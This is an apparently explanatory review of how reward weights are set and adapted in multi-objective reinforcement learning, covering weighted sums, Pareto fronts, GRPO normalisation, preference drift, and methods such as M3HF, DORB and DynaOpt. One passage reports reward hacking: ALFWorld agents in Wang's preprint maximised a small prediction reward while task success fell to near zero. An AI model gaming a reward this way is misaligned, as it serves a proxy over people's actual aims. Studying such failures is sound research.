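# Adapting reward weights to changing human preferences in reinforcement learning

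## How a weighted reward works and why its weights might need to change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers have used it for game-playing programs and robots, and now also for the large language models behind chatbots. People usually care about several things at once, so developers write several reward terms, multiply each by a number (its reward weight) and add the results. The weights set how much of one thing the system should give up for another. People may later want a different trade-off, or may find that they described the original one poorly. Somebody then has to decide what to change.

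### The weighted sum

A software agent in a simulated kitchen might have two reward terms, one that gives points for delivering dishes and one for keeping the counters tidy. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents in this kind of kitchen, using a version of the cooking game Overcooked.

The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, here one shift in the kitchen. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the usual form, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With K terms, the reward at each step is

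R = w1 R1 + w2 R2 + ... + wK RK

A return adds up rewards, and the order of adding makes no difference. So if the weights stay fixed during the episode, the return on the weighted reward equals the weighted sum of the returns on the separate terms. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a short derivation. Two numbers per policy, its returns on the two terms, are therefore enough to compare policies in the kitchen.

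Policy A is fast and messy, with a return of 10 on delivery and 2 on tidiness. Policy B is slower and cleaner, with returns of 6 and 9. With weights of 0.7 for delivery and 0.3 for tidiness, A scores 7.6 and B scores 6.9. With equal weights of 0.5, A scores 6 and B scores 7.5. If the delivery weight is w1 and the tidiness weight is 1 − w1, the two policies tie when 10 w1 + 2(1 − w1) = 6 w1 + 9(1 − w1), which gives w1 = 7/11, or about 0.64. A ranks higher above that value and B ranks higher below it, so lowering the delivery weight from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the ranking, but lowering it from 0.65 to 0.62 does.

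### Outcomes that no fixed weights select

Neither A nor B is better than the other on both terms. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and if A and B were the only policies, both would be on it. A third policy, C, with returns of 8 and 5, would also be on the front, since A is messier and B is slower. But C has a higher weighted sum than A only when the delivery weight is below 0.6, and a higher one than B only when that weight is above two thirds. No weight meets both conditions, so a developer who prefers C cannot get it from a fixed weighted sum.

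Maximizing a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across a plot of the outcomes until it touches the outermost point. C lies in a shallow dent between A and B, so the line never touches it. Lu and colleagues use the general form of this argument, with planes in place of lines, to conclude that fixed weights cannot reach the non-convex parts of the front.

The argument is sound, but dents are less common than it may suggest. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each shift and plays A on heads and B on tails. Its average return is 8 on delivery and 5.5 on tidiness, which beats C. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves the general point for the standard model of sequential decisions. If randomised policies are allowed, the achievable long-term returns form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners correspond to deterministic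 policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same geometry for long-run average costs. The limit on fixed weights therefore matters when the policy has to be deterministic, when training cannot find the right mixture, or when an owner wants every shift to be reasonably tidy rather than only a good average. Lu and colleagues base their argument on the highly non-linear mapping from a network's parameters to its returns. That non-linearity affects what training will find, but does not by itself create a dent in the set of achievable returns.

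Even without dents, no weighted sum makes the half-and-half mixture of A and B the only winner. When the first term's weight is exactly 7/11, A, B and every mixture of them tie; above that A alone wins, and below it B alone wins. Other ways of combining the terms avoid this problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal of 10 and 9 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the largest shortfalls are 2.8 for A, 2.4 for B and 1.6 for C, so C wins among the three.

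### Weight is not the same as influence

Multiplying both kitchen weights, 0.7 and 0.3, by ten raises A's score from 7.6 to 76 and B's from 6.9 to 69. A still wins by the same ratio, because the ranking on reward alone depends only on the ratio of the weights, but training can go differently. In the simplest algorithms, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the network, grows in proportion to the reward, so the steps become ten times as large unless the optimiser rescales them. Developers also often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to keep the system from losing what it could already do. Larger weights make the reward count for more against this penalty. If the penalty is 2 for A and 1 for B, B wins by 5.9 to 5.6 with the original weights, but A wins by 74 to 68 with the tenfold weights.

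Much current work on language models uses an algorithm for which overall size matters far less. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each output against the others:

advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

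An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full objective, in which the penalty for leaving a reference policy is separate from the reward and has its own coefficient. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the advantage doesn't change. With only two outputs per group, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). A group of one shift by A and one by B would therefore give the same advantages at a delivery weight of 0.7 as at 0.99. Groups are usually much larger than two, and in those the ratio of the weights does affect the advantages.

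The division can also cancel the weight of a single term. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in the text simulator ALFWorld and added a small reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed the task, this term could supply most of the variation in reward, and dividing by that variation scaled it up to full size. Wang set the term's coefficient at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached roughly 7 to 9 in either direction in all three runs, with no trend, and all three runs ended with task success at or near zero. In the collapsed runs, the agents' predictions had become almost perfect. This is reward hacking, in which the reward being optimised rises while what people wanted gets worse. The result comes from one author's preprint, and the cancellation holds only while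 the small term dominates the group's variation, but it follows from simple algebra and the three runs are consistent with it.

Dropping the division helps in some settings but not others. It brought Wang's agents back to the level of agents trained without the extra term. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), using a reward model fitted to human comparisons, also reports better and more varied text without the division. But in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, and 0% of its outputs were correctly formatted without the division, compared with 76% with it.

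Each term's scale and spread also matter. If the kitchen's designer marks tidiness out of 100 where she used to mark it out of 10, the tidiness returns become 20 and 90, and B wins by 31.2 to 13 with the weights unchanged. If every shift the agent tries scores 9 on tidiness, the tidiness term adds the same amount to every total, so its weight has no influence on which shift wins. Within a group of outputs, a term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary.

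Real reward mixtures can be badly lopsided in this respect. Liu and colleagues trained with a format term that ranged from 0 to 1 and a correctness term that ranged from −3 to 3. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines two rewards that need no human labels, and when the two were simply added, one dominated the gradient for each token by roughly a factor of ten. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with three terms, in which the variance of one large-scale term makes up about 91% of the quantity GRPO divides by. All three papers propose some form of normalisation that treats the terms separately. Liu and colleagues, for instance, standardise each term within the group before applying the weights.

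Even when reward terms have the same scale, changing a weight to match people's new preferences may not change the model's behaviour in proportion. Liu and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with two terms, each either 0 or 1, for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They held the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain this by suggesting that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns it first at almost any weight. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, the model kept to the limit steadily less as they lowered the length weight.

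### Weights fitted to comparisons

The owner of a kitchen can rarely say that tidiness is worth 0.3. She can watch two shifts and say which she prefers. Many systems therefore learn their reward from such comparisons, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s. If r(x) is the reward of output x, the model puts the probability that a person prefers x to y at

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

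Fitting means finding the rewards, or the weights inside them, that make the recorded choices most probable. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the rewards of A and B differ by 0.7, and under the formula the owner chooses A about 67% of the time. If both weights were ten times larger, the difference would be 7 and she would choose A more than 99.9% of the time. So the overall size of the weights is meaningful here, because it describes how consistently people choose.

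The standard model assumes that one fixed reward explains all the choices, so a comparison from January counts as much as one from June. Suppose the owner's weights were 0.7 and 0.3 for the first half of her comparisons between A and B, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second half. She would choose A about 67% of the time at first and 18% later, or 43% overall. If the weights must add up to one, the pooled data give a delivery weight of about 0.61, which was not her weight in either half. More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

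### Three reasons for changing the weights

That owner has changed her ranking of A and B, while the dishes, the counters and the policies have stayed the same. This is preference drift. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) likewise distinguishes a fixed decision problem from changing preferences about it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. They point out that existing training methods assume a single static reward, which leaves open whether her earlier or later preferences should count, and that the assistant's own behaviour may have contributed to the change.

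A different owner wanted a tidy kitchen all along, but she set the tidiness weight at 0.3 because she had never seen an agent stack dirty plates on the floor to save four seconds. After seeing this, she raises the weight or asks for a new term. Her preference hasn't changed, but she has learned how her weights affect the agent's behaviour. Roijers and colleagues explain that this should be common because choosing weights means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues build their method around this difficulty. At most five times in a training run, people watch recordings of the agents and comment on what is going wrong.

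Both owners complain about mess, so they look alike in the data. One way to tell them apart would be to show each owner a recording she has already judged. If she judges it differently this time, her standards have probably changed. If she doesn't, the change is probably in the agent or in what she knows about it. Most published methods for adapting weights include no such check and respond to new feedback, or to how training is going, whatever the cause.

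A reward term can saturate without any change in what people want or know. A term is saturated when nearly all outputs score the same on it, so it no longer helps to tell better from worse. Terms saturate at different times. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with one term at a time, it reached its best conciseness at about step 165 and its best clarity only after step 240. They argue that fixed weights waste effort on terms that have stopped improving. In GRPO, a fully saturated term wastes little, because identical scores cancel when the algorithm subtracts the mean, so the waste must come mostly from terms that are nearly saturated. An owner whose agent has mastered tidiness still wants a tidy kitchen, so lowering the tidiness weight at that point is a decision about training and doesn't mean she values tidiness less.

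### Five views of what to change

Researchers who agree that a fixed weighted sum is not enough disagree about which part of the system should move.

- Some adjust the weights in response to recent human feedback, letting older feedback fade and checking new feedback against the task score, which is performance on the original reward.
- Lu and colleagues, among others, adjust the weights by training progress, so that effort goes to the terms on which the policy can still improve.
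- Another approach works on the preference data, and discounts old comparisons by age so that the fitted reward follows recent choices.
- It is also possible to keep the reward terms fixed and change the trade-off on which the policy acts, a line of work that includes *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).
- The most far-reaching proposal is to replace the reward terms themselves during training, when the existing ones have saturated or miss a fault that people have come to notice.

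## Decaying old feedback and testing new feedback against the task score

A comment on an agent's behaviour usually concerns a fault the agent has at the time. Telling a chef to fetch the onion helps while the chef ignores the onion, but does little once the chef fetches it reliably. Old feedback should therefore count for less over time. M3HF, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025 and tried in the simulated kitchen, uses a single update rule to decay old feedback and test new feedback against the task score.

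Their formal model gives a good reason for letting feedback fade. It treats a comment as a function of the policy the human reviewer would follow and the policies the agents follow now. When the agents improve, the difference between the two changes, so the comments change too, even if the reviewer's idea of a good shift stays the same. An old comment may therefore describe a difference that no longer exists.

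The check against the task score addresses a separate problem, which is that reviewers make mistakes. M3HF accepts comments from people with little expertise, and some of their advice will be useless or wrong. The original reward is already available, so using it to test whether a new comment helped takes no further human effort.

### From a comment to a reward term

In each feedback round, the agents train until a set number of episodes has passed or progress stalls, then pause for review. Wang and colleagues count progress as stalled when average return changes by less than some threshold from one window of episodes to the next. A run of about 25,000 episodes has at most five reviews, so each plain-language comment has to guide roughly 5,000 episodes of training.

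A language model turns the comment into a reward term in two steps. It first splits the comment into advice for particular agents and advice for all of them. For each agent it then picks a template, fills in the details and returns a short Python function. The templates include a penalty for distance between two things, a reward for a particular action, and a reward for getting an object into a particular state, such as chopped. If the reviewer wants the red chef to take charge of the onion, the new term is

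R_new = −(distance between the red chef and the onion)

Templates limit the damage the language model can do, since it chooses from a set list instead of inventing a reward. They also limit what a reviewer can usefully ask for. A comment about distances, actions or objects is easy to turn into a reward, but a request for better teamwork has no obvious template.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly for stating objectives in plain language and having a model write the reward code. One of its examples is an instruction that robots should work together efficiently without collisions. This is easier to write than a formula, but the training algorithm still needs a number at every step. The generated code therefore still contains weights, and someone, or the model, has to set how much delay is acceptable to avoid one collision.

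### The weight update in order

Each agent has its own reward pool. Suppose the pool holds M terms, including the new one, numbered from oldest (1) to newest (M). The update then works as follows.

1. The new term gets a starting weight. In the main text this is 1/(|P| + 1), where |P| is the number of terms in the pool. In the pseudocode, Algorithm 1, it is 1/|P|.
2. Every older term m has its weight multiplied by α^(M−m), where the decay factor α lies between 0 and 1. The next-newest term shrinks by α, the one before it by α², and so on.
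3. Renormalisation divides all the weights by their sum.
4. If the task score has risen, the newest term's weight goes up by a small amount β. Otherwise it goes down by β, but never below zero.

Under a literal reading of the text, the two formulas give different starting weights, because the new term joins the pool before its weight is set. The weights would be the same if the pool were counted without the new term.

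The text and Algorithm 1 also differ on when the change in task score is known. The text compares the policy trained on the new reward with the policy trained on the previous one, which is possible only after the agents have trained for another round. In Algorithm 1, the change is already available in the round that adds the term.

The timing of the adjustment affects what the test measures. If the adjustment comes before the agents have trained on the new term, it reflects the effects of earlier terms instead. If it comes afterwards, the agents have already trained for a whole round with the term at its unadjusted weight, and the next comment is about to arrive. The adjustment then affects training only once the term is no longer the newest, and an adjustment for the last comment comes too late to affect any training. The appendix of a preprint of the paper gives yet another version of the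 rule, which applies the decay factor once, to the newest term.

### What happens to the original reward

As written, the algorithm pools the original task reward with the terms made from comments. The task reward is the oldest term, so it decays fastest.

This example uses α = 0.9, a starting weight of 1/|P|, and no β step. The original reward begins alone with a weight of 1. When the first comment arrives, the new term starts at 1/2 and the original shrinks to 0.9. Dividing both by their sum, 1.4, gives 0.64 for the original and 0.36 for the new term. The table continues the calculation for five rounds. These numbers come from applying the published rule by hand, and the code Wang and colleagues ran may differ.

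| After round | Original reward | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 | Comment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 | | | |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | | |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The decay compounds because the original reward's weight is multiplied by 0.9 in the first round, 0.9² in the second and so on up to 0.9⁵ in the fifth. The combined factor is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, before renormalisation. Some of the fall would happen without decay, because every new term takes a share of the total weight. The original would end at 0.29 with no decay, and at 0.25 if every older term shrank by a constant factor of 0.9 per round. With the growing exponents, it ends at 0.14.

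In this example the newest term is never the heaviest, although Wang and colleagues want the rule to emphasise recent feedback. After round five it has a weight of 0.18, while the two comments before it have about 0.20 each. The starting weight falls as the pool grows, from 1/2 for the first comment to 1/6 for the fifth, and a decay factor of 0.9 doesn't reduce the older weights enough to offset this. A single upward β step of a little over 0.02 in the last round would make the newest term the heaviest. With the text's starting weight, 1/(|P| + 1), the original reward is the heaviest term throughout and ends at about 0.20.

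A weight of 0.14 may also overstate how much the original task still counts. Delivering a correct salad earns 200 points once, while a distance term applies at every step. A chef who stays three squares from the onion for a full episode of 200 steps gets −600 on that term, ignoring discounting. At the weights after round one, the delivery adds 128 points and the distance penalty subtracts 216. The published formula doesn't rescale the terms, so a comment can dominate the total well before it has the largest weight. Conversely, a term that gives one point for a rare action would barely affect the total.

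### What the task-score check can detect

The β step depends only on whether the task score rose or fell, so a gain of half a point and a gain of 100 points both add β. Scores vary from run to run, so a useless term will sometimes pass by luck and a useful one will sometimes fail.

The test is also systematically biased, because the agents train for another round between the two measurements, and agents that are still learning tend to improve whatever the new term is. The test will therefore be easier to pass early in training and harder later, when scores level off. Comparing two copies of the agents, one trained with the new term and one without it, would isolate the term's effect but require twice the training.

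The test also doesn't separate one agent's advice from another's, because in the paper's formal set-up all the agents receive the same task reward. If one comment produces a helpful term for the red chef and a harmful one for the blue chef, both terms get the same result. And if a reviewer has really changed her mind about what she wants, the test may mark down her new term because the score still measures the old task.

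A failed test also does little to restore the original reward. If β is 0.1, the other settings are as in the table, and all five comments fail, the original reward ends with about 22% of the total weight and the five rejected terms share the other 78%. This is because the rule lowers each rejected term only once, by a small fixed amount, and then treats it like any other term in the pool. A stricter rule would delete failed terms or set a minimum weight for the original reward. Wang and colleagues prove a proposition about robustness to noisy feedback, but it assumes that reviewers' errors average out to zero.

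### The kitchen experiments

The test kitchen is a seven-by-seven grid with three agents, one tomato, one lettuce, one onion, two plates and two cutting boards. Each agent sees only the five-by-five area around it and doesn't know the recipe. It chooses among ready-made actions, such as fetching the lettuce or going to a cutting board, which makes learning easier than choosing every step. Wang and colleagues used three layouts: an open one (A), a more cramped one (B), and one with a partition (C), where agents on either side have to cooperate. The agents had to make either a lettuce and tomato salad or one that also contained onion.

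The experiments compared M3HF with two standard algorithms that received no comments: IPPO, in which each agent learns separately, and MAPPO, in which agents learn separate policies but share an estimate of how well the team is doing. They also compared it with the average of two earlier methods designed for ready-made actions. With three random seeds per setting, M3HF performed best in all six combinations of layout and recipe. On the simpler salad, it reached the best possible performance in fewer than five feedback rounds.

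M3HF trains its agents with IPPO, so its lead over IPPO alone shows that the comments, templates and weights together helped. It doesn't show that adapting the weights helped, because IPPO alone had none of the extra reward terms. The evidence on adapting the weights comes from a smaller set of runs on layout B with the three-vegetable salad, scored on the original reward.

| Version | Average return, with standard deviation |
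|---|---|
| Comments converted directly into rewards | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Language-model parsing, no weight adjustment | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Feedback only at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Adding the weight adjustment raised the return by 34 points, about three times the larger of the two standard deviations. Three seeds is a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This is the best direct evidence that adjusting the weights helps. There is still a lot of room for improvement, since a perfect episode with this salad is worth just under 230 points by the reward values in the paper's appendix.

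The 34-point gain could come entirely from fading old feedback (decay), entirely from testing new feedback (the β step), or from both, because there was no version with only one of them. The baseline is also unclear, since "no weight adjustment" might mean equal weights or something else. With equal weights and five comments, the original reward would have a weight of 1/6, or about 0.17. That is close to the 0.14 in the worked example, so if the baseline used equal weights, the gain probably didn't come from protecting the original reward.

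Agents scored low when they received feedback only at the start, which supports repeated review. At the start, a reviewer can watch only untrained agents and cannot know that they will later learn to deliver the wrong salad. However, the agents with repeated review may also have received more feedback in total, so a fairer test would give both groups the same number of comments.

Another table in the paper gives M3HF a return of 164.8 at training iteration 400 of 1,000. That is 62 points above 102.7, a gap nearly twice the measured benefit of weight adjustment. The two numbers may come from different settings or averaging methods. Until that is clear, the ranking of the four versions is more reliable than any single return.

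### Misleading comments, a machine reviewer and football

To test poor feedback, Wang and colleagues gave the agents misleading comments in every round. One comment claimed that the agents had completed the salads and had nothing to improve, when they had coordinated badly. The agents ended up performing slightly worse than IPPO, but training didn't collapse, and Wang and colleagues take this as support for their weight adjustment.

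This is a fairly gentle test. A comment that there is nothing to improve contains no instruction, so any reward term built from it may have had little effect. Advice to stand in front of the delivery counter and block the other chefs would be a much harder test. The worked example also suggests that the test was gentle. Under the published rule, terms from misleading comments would have held most of the total weight by the end, and strongly harmful terms should then have done far more damage. Either these terms were nearly harmless, or the code kept more weight on the original reward than the published rule does.

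Wang and colleagues also replaced the human reviewer with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, and gave it one frame per second. Its comments read like a person's but were vague, and they brought little benefit. Its advice was to coordinate better, but the agents' actual mistakes were using the wrong ingredients and not chopping and mixing them before serving. The model dates from 2024 and Google has replaced it several times since, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It does show why the templates need specific comments, and it casts doubt on the hope that any plain-language description will be enough.

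The published version adds a test in a football simulator, with five players a side against the hard built-in opponent. A match lasts 3,000 steps, and reviewers typically watched a one-minute recording of the opening attack. They gave advice such as telling players to run into space. M3HF beat the other methods on most measures, including win rate, total movement and good shots.

Win rate is the most informative of these measures. Players rewarded for running into space will almost inevitably move more, so higher total movement mainly shows that they followed the advice. Still, football is very different from making salad, so the result makes it less likely that the method works only because its templates suit a kitchen.

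### Missing details

The hyperparameter table lists about 15 settings but omits α and β, the two numbers that define the weight update. The results could depend heavily on them. With α = 0.5 instead of 0.9, and everything else as in the worked example, the original reward would fall to about 0.03% of the total after five rounds. The paper gives no link to code that would show which values were used.

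Smaller inconsistencies would also make the system harder to rebuild. The preprint gives the penalty for delivering the wrong food as 50 points in the main text and 5 in the appendix. The prompt for splitting up comments labels the chefs 1 to 3, but its answer format starts with agent 0. A language model that followed the format too literally could send advice to the wrong chef.

Wang and colleagues' lay summary for the conference website describes relabelling past experiences with the new rewards, but the paper describes no such step. IPPO normally learns from fresh experience and then discards it, so there would be little to relabel. The summary may just be loosely worded, but relabelling would be a major part of the method in an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience.

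### Related work since M3HF

No independent replication of these experiments appears to exist as of October 2026. Research on learning from human feedback with several agents is still sparse, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "remarkably limited". That paper studies feedback that an attacker has deliberately corrupted, which is a harder problem than honest mistakes that cancel out. It bounds how much any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, and the bound grows with the square root of the corrupted share of the data. But the method learns from a fixed dataset, so it offers no evidence on whether weights should change during training.

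*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) used a language model to choose the weights. In each round, the model received the agent's success rate, average speed and other measurements, along with the weights from earlier rounds, and proposed new weights. A human expert did the same task under the same conditions. Over five rounds, the language model made its largest gains early and the agents' behaviour became more consistent, while the expert's large adjustments sometimes made performance worse. Unlike the β step, the model could use the size of a change as well as its direction, and could revise any weight. But it was responding to measured performance, with no human comments on the agents' behaviour.

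*CRAFT* (2025), a system for teaching several robots a sequence of tasks, takes an approach similar to M3HF's fading of old feedback. When a reward fails, a language model rewrites it, with advice in the prompt to put more weight on the current task but keep rewards from past tasks so that the robots don't forget those tasks. The total reward must also stay between 0 and 1, which partly addresses the scale problem. The language model chooses how quickly the old rewards fade. Forgetting is a risk in M3HF too, because its growing exponents reduce the oldest terms fastest, whether or not the agents still need them.

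A weight update that helps with one learning algorithm may do serious harm with another. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model converted an operator's instructions into five reward weights, which were updated during training. On a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, success was 74.4% without the extra reward, 15.2% when the weights changed freely, and 86.7% when the changes were smoothed. The learning algorithm reused stored experience, and the researchers attribute much of the failure to old rewards that no longer matched the current weights. M3HF avoids this problem by using IPPO.

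### Feedback changed, but the reviewers' wishes did not

In all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agents' task stays the same from start to finish. The kitchen has one recipe per run, the football team's goal is always to win, and the original reward measures success throughout. In the formal model, the reviewer has a single policy that doesn't change between rounds.

M3HF tracks feedback, but its experiments don't directly test preference drift. Such a test would change the reviewer's preference halfway through training, for instance from fast deliveries to a tidy kitchen, and then score the agents by the new preference. Decay might help the agents adapt, because old comments about speed would lose weight, but the β step might hinder them if tidier agents delivered fewer salads. The test would also have to separate the effects of these two mechanisms, which the existing ablation doesn't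 do.

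## Setting weights by training progress

M3HF slightly adjusts the weight of the newest comment when the task score rises or falls. Other researchers set the weights entirely from measurements taken during training, without human comments. They reason that a policy can learn only a limited amount from each batch of outputs, so the weights should favor the reward terms on which it can still improve.

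Most of this work assumes that people's aims stay fixed and only the best way to train for them changes. Researchers disagree about how to tell which reward terms the policy can still improve on. Some give more weight to terms that are improving, and others to terms that are furthest behind.

### Bandits that pick one reward at a time

The older methods borrow from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler doesn't know which of several slot machines pays best and has to divide her plays between trying them all and returning to the best one so far. In *DORB*, Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) treated each reward term as one of the machines, or arms. They trained language models to write questions about a passage and to turn database facts into sentences, with three automatic metrics as rewards for each task. After each stretch of training on one metric, a bandit algorithm called Exp3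 picked the metric for the next stretch.

Exp3 keeps a score a_i for each of K arms and picks arm i with probability

p_i = (1 − γ) a_i / (a_1 + ... + a_K) + γ / K

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives every arm some chance of selection. If arm i brings a payoff r, its score becomes

a_i × exp(γ r / (K p_i))

and the other scores stay the same. Dividing by p_i compensates for uneven sampling. An arm that comes up a tenth as often gets ten times the credit per pick.

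In DORB, the payoff is the model's average validation score across all the metrics, with each metric rescaled against its own recent history. A model that is still improving will tend to beat its recent history whichever metric it trains on, so every arm's payoff is biased upward. M3HF's task-score check has the same bias, but the bias does less harm in DORB because the bandit only has to rank the arms.

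A second version of DORB puts a controller above several bandits. The controller finds the metric with the lowest rescaled score, and that metric's own bandit then picks which reward to train on. In question generation, the lowest-scoring metric was usually ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. But its bandit didn't mainly choose ROUGE-L as the reward, and often chose the other two metrics, which reward good paraphrases and answerable questions. Training on a different reward may therefore be the best way to raise a lagging score, but most later rules for lagging terms don't allow for this.

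Crowdworkers rated the relevance of the generated questions at 4.56 out of 5 for the single bandit and 4.55 for the version with a controller, against 4.40 for a model that alternated between rewards in a fixed pattern. Coherence hardly changed. Picking metrics at random did about as well as fixed alternation on the automatic scores, which suggests that the bandit's choices mattered and that varying the metric wasn't enough by itself. Pasunuru and colleagues did not compare either version with a fixed weighted sum, because searching for the best weights would take too many runs, though testing equal weights would have taken only one.

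### Raising one weight in a mixture

In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write reflections, the replies in which a counsellor restates or deepens what a client has said. Three rewards measured reflection quality, fluency and coherence. Their method, DynaOpt, trains on all three at once and uses a bandit algorithm, Exp3, to choose which reward's weight to raise or to leave the weights unchanged. Each choice is scored by the total improvement in the three validation scores since the previous round.

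When the bandit picks term i, its reward weight w_i becomes

w_i × exp(γ / (K p_i))

and renormalisation follows. This is the Exp3 formula with the payoff set to 1, so the exponent is always positive and a chosen weight always grows before renormalisation. The other weights fall only because the total has to stay at one. Suppose the three weights start at 1/3, all four arms are equally likely and γ is 0.1. The chosen weight grows by about 10.5% and ends at 0.356 after renormalisation, while the other two fall to 0.322. If a choice turns out badly, the bandit becomes less likely to repeat it, but no step directly reverses the increase.

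The published formula reuses the Exp3 update for the reward weights, so on average the bandit gives no term a lasting advantage. The bandit chooses term i with probability p_i, and the logarithm of that term's weight then rises by γ/(K p_i). Terms chosen more often get proportionally smaller increases, which makes the expected rise γ/K for every term. In a short run, the bandit may never choose the unlikely terms, so the weights can still favor the likely ones for a while. The released code may also calculate the step differently. A control run with randomly changing weights would show how much the bandit's choices contribute.

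Two experts in the counselling method rated a sample of replies from one training run of each system. They used a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 corresponds to a simple reflection. Their average ratings were as follows.

| System | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaOpt | 32.1 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| Equal weights | 28.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| DORB | 25.3 | 55.9 | 62.8 |

DynaOpt has the best reflections, but it leads equal weights by less than four points, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 sampled replies. In the automatic scores, averaged over five runs, reflection quality also rose more with DynaOpt (7.8% over the supervised starting model) than with equal weights (4.5%), while fluency and coherence rose slightly less. Min and colleagues seem to have found a different trade-off that favours reflection, the hardest of the three terms to improve.

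The model was T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters and was already small in 2024. Even the best system's average score was well below that of a simple reflection, so the results provide little evidence about models that can already do the task.

### Rewarding new trade-offs

Lu and colleagues propose two methods for larger language models. The first is for users who have already set their weights. It keeps those weights fixed and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a number that depends on whether the latest version of the model, called a checkpoint, has extended the Pareto front.

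They measure the extension by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outcomes covers. In the kitchen example, policy A scored 10 on delivery and 2 on tidiness, and B scored 6 and 9. Measured from zero, A covers a rectangle of area 20 and B one of area 54. The rectangles overlap by 12, so together they cover 62. Policy C, with scores of 8 and 5, adds 6. C therefore earns credit even though no fixed weighted sum of the two terms would select it.

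The multiplier for the next training step is

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(gain in hypervolume)

The tanh function is zero at zero and levels off at one, so the multiplier runs from 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing to almost 2 when it adds a lot. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5 because a multiplier of zero made answers longer and less accurate. The multiplier also depends on the scale used to score the terms. C's gain of 6 gives a multiplier of almost 2, but if the designer scores both terms from 0 to 1, the same policy's gain is 0.06 and its multiplier is only 0.59.

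The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the Math500 collection of maths problems. The three terms rewarded correct answers, short answers and clearly marked steps. The results were mixed with GRPO as the training algorithm. Each figure in the table is an average over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

| User's weights (accuracy, brevity, clarity) | Measure | Fixed weights alone | With the multiplier |
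|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Accuracy | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| | Length in tokens | 701 | 619 |
| Equal | Accuracy | 0.832 | 0.825 |
| | Length in tokens | 687 | 683 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | Accuracy | 0.837 | 0.840 |
| | Length in tokens | 650 | 731 |

These differences are probably noise, because GRPO's division cancels any number that multiplies every reward in a group. The two columns therefore describe almost the same training procedure, unless the implementation departs from standard GRPO, for example by adding a penalty to the reward after the multiplication. The length differences also look like noise, with 82 tokens saved in one setting and 81 added in another.

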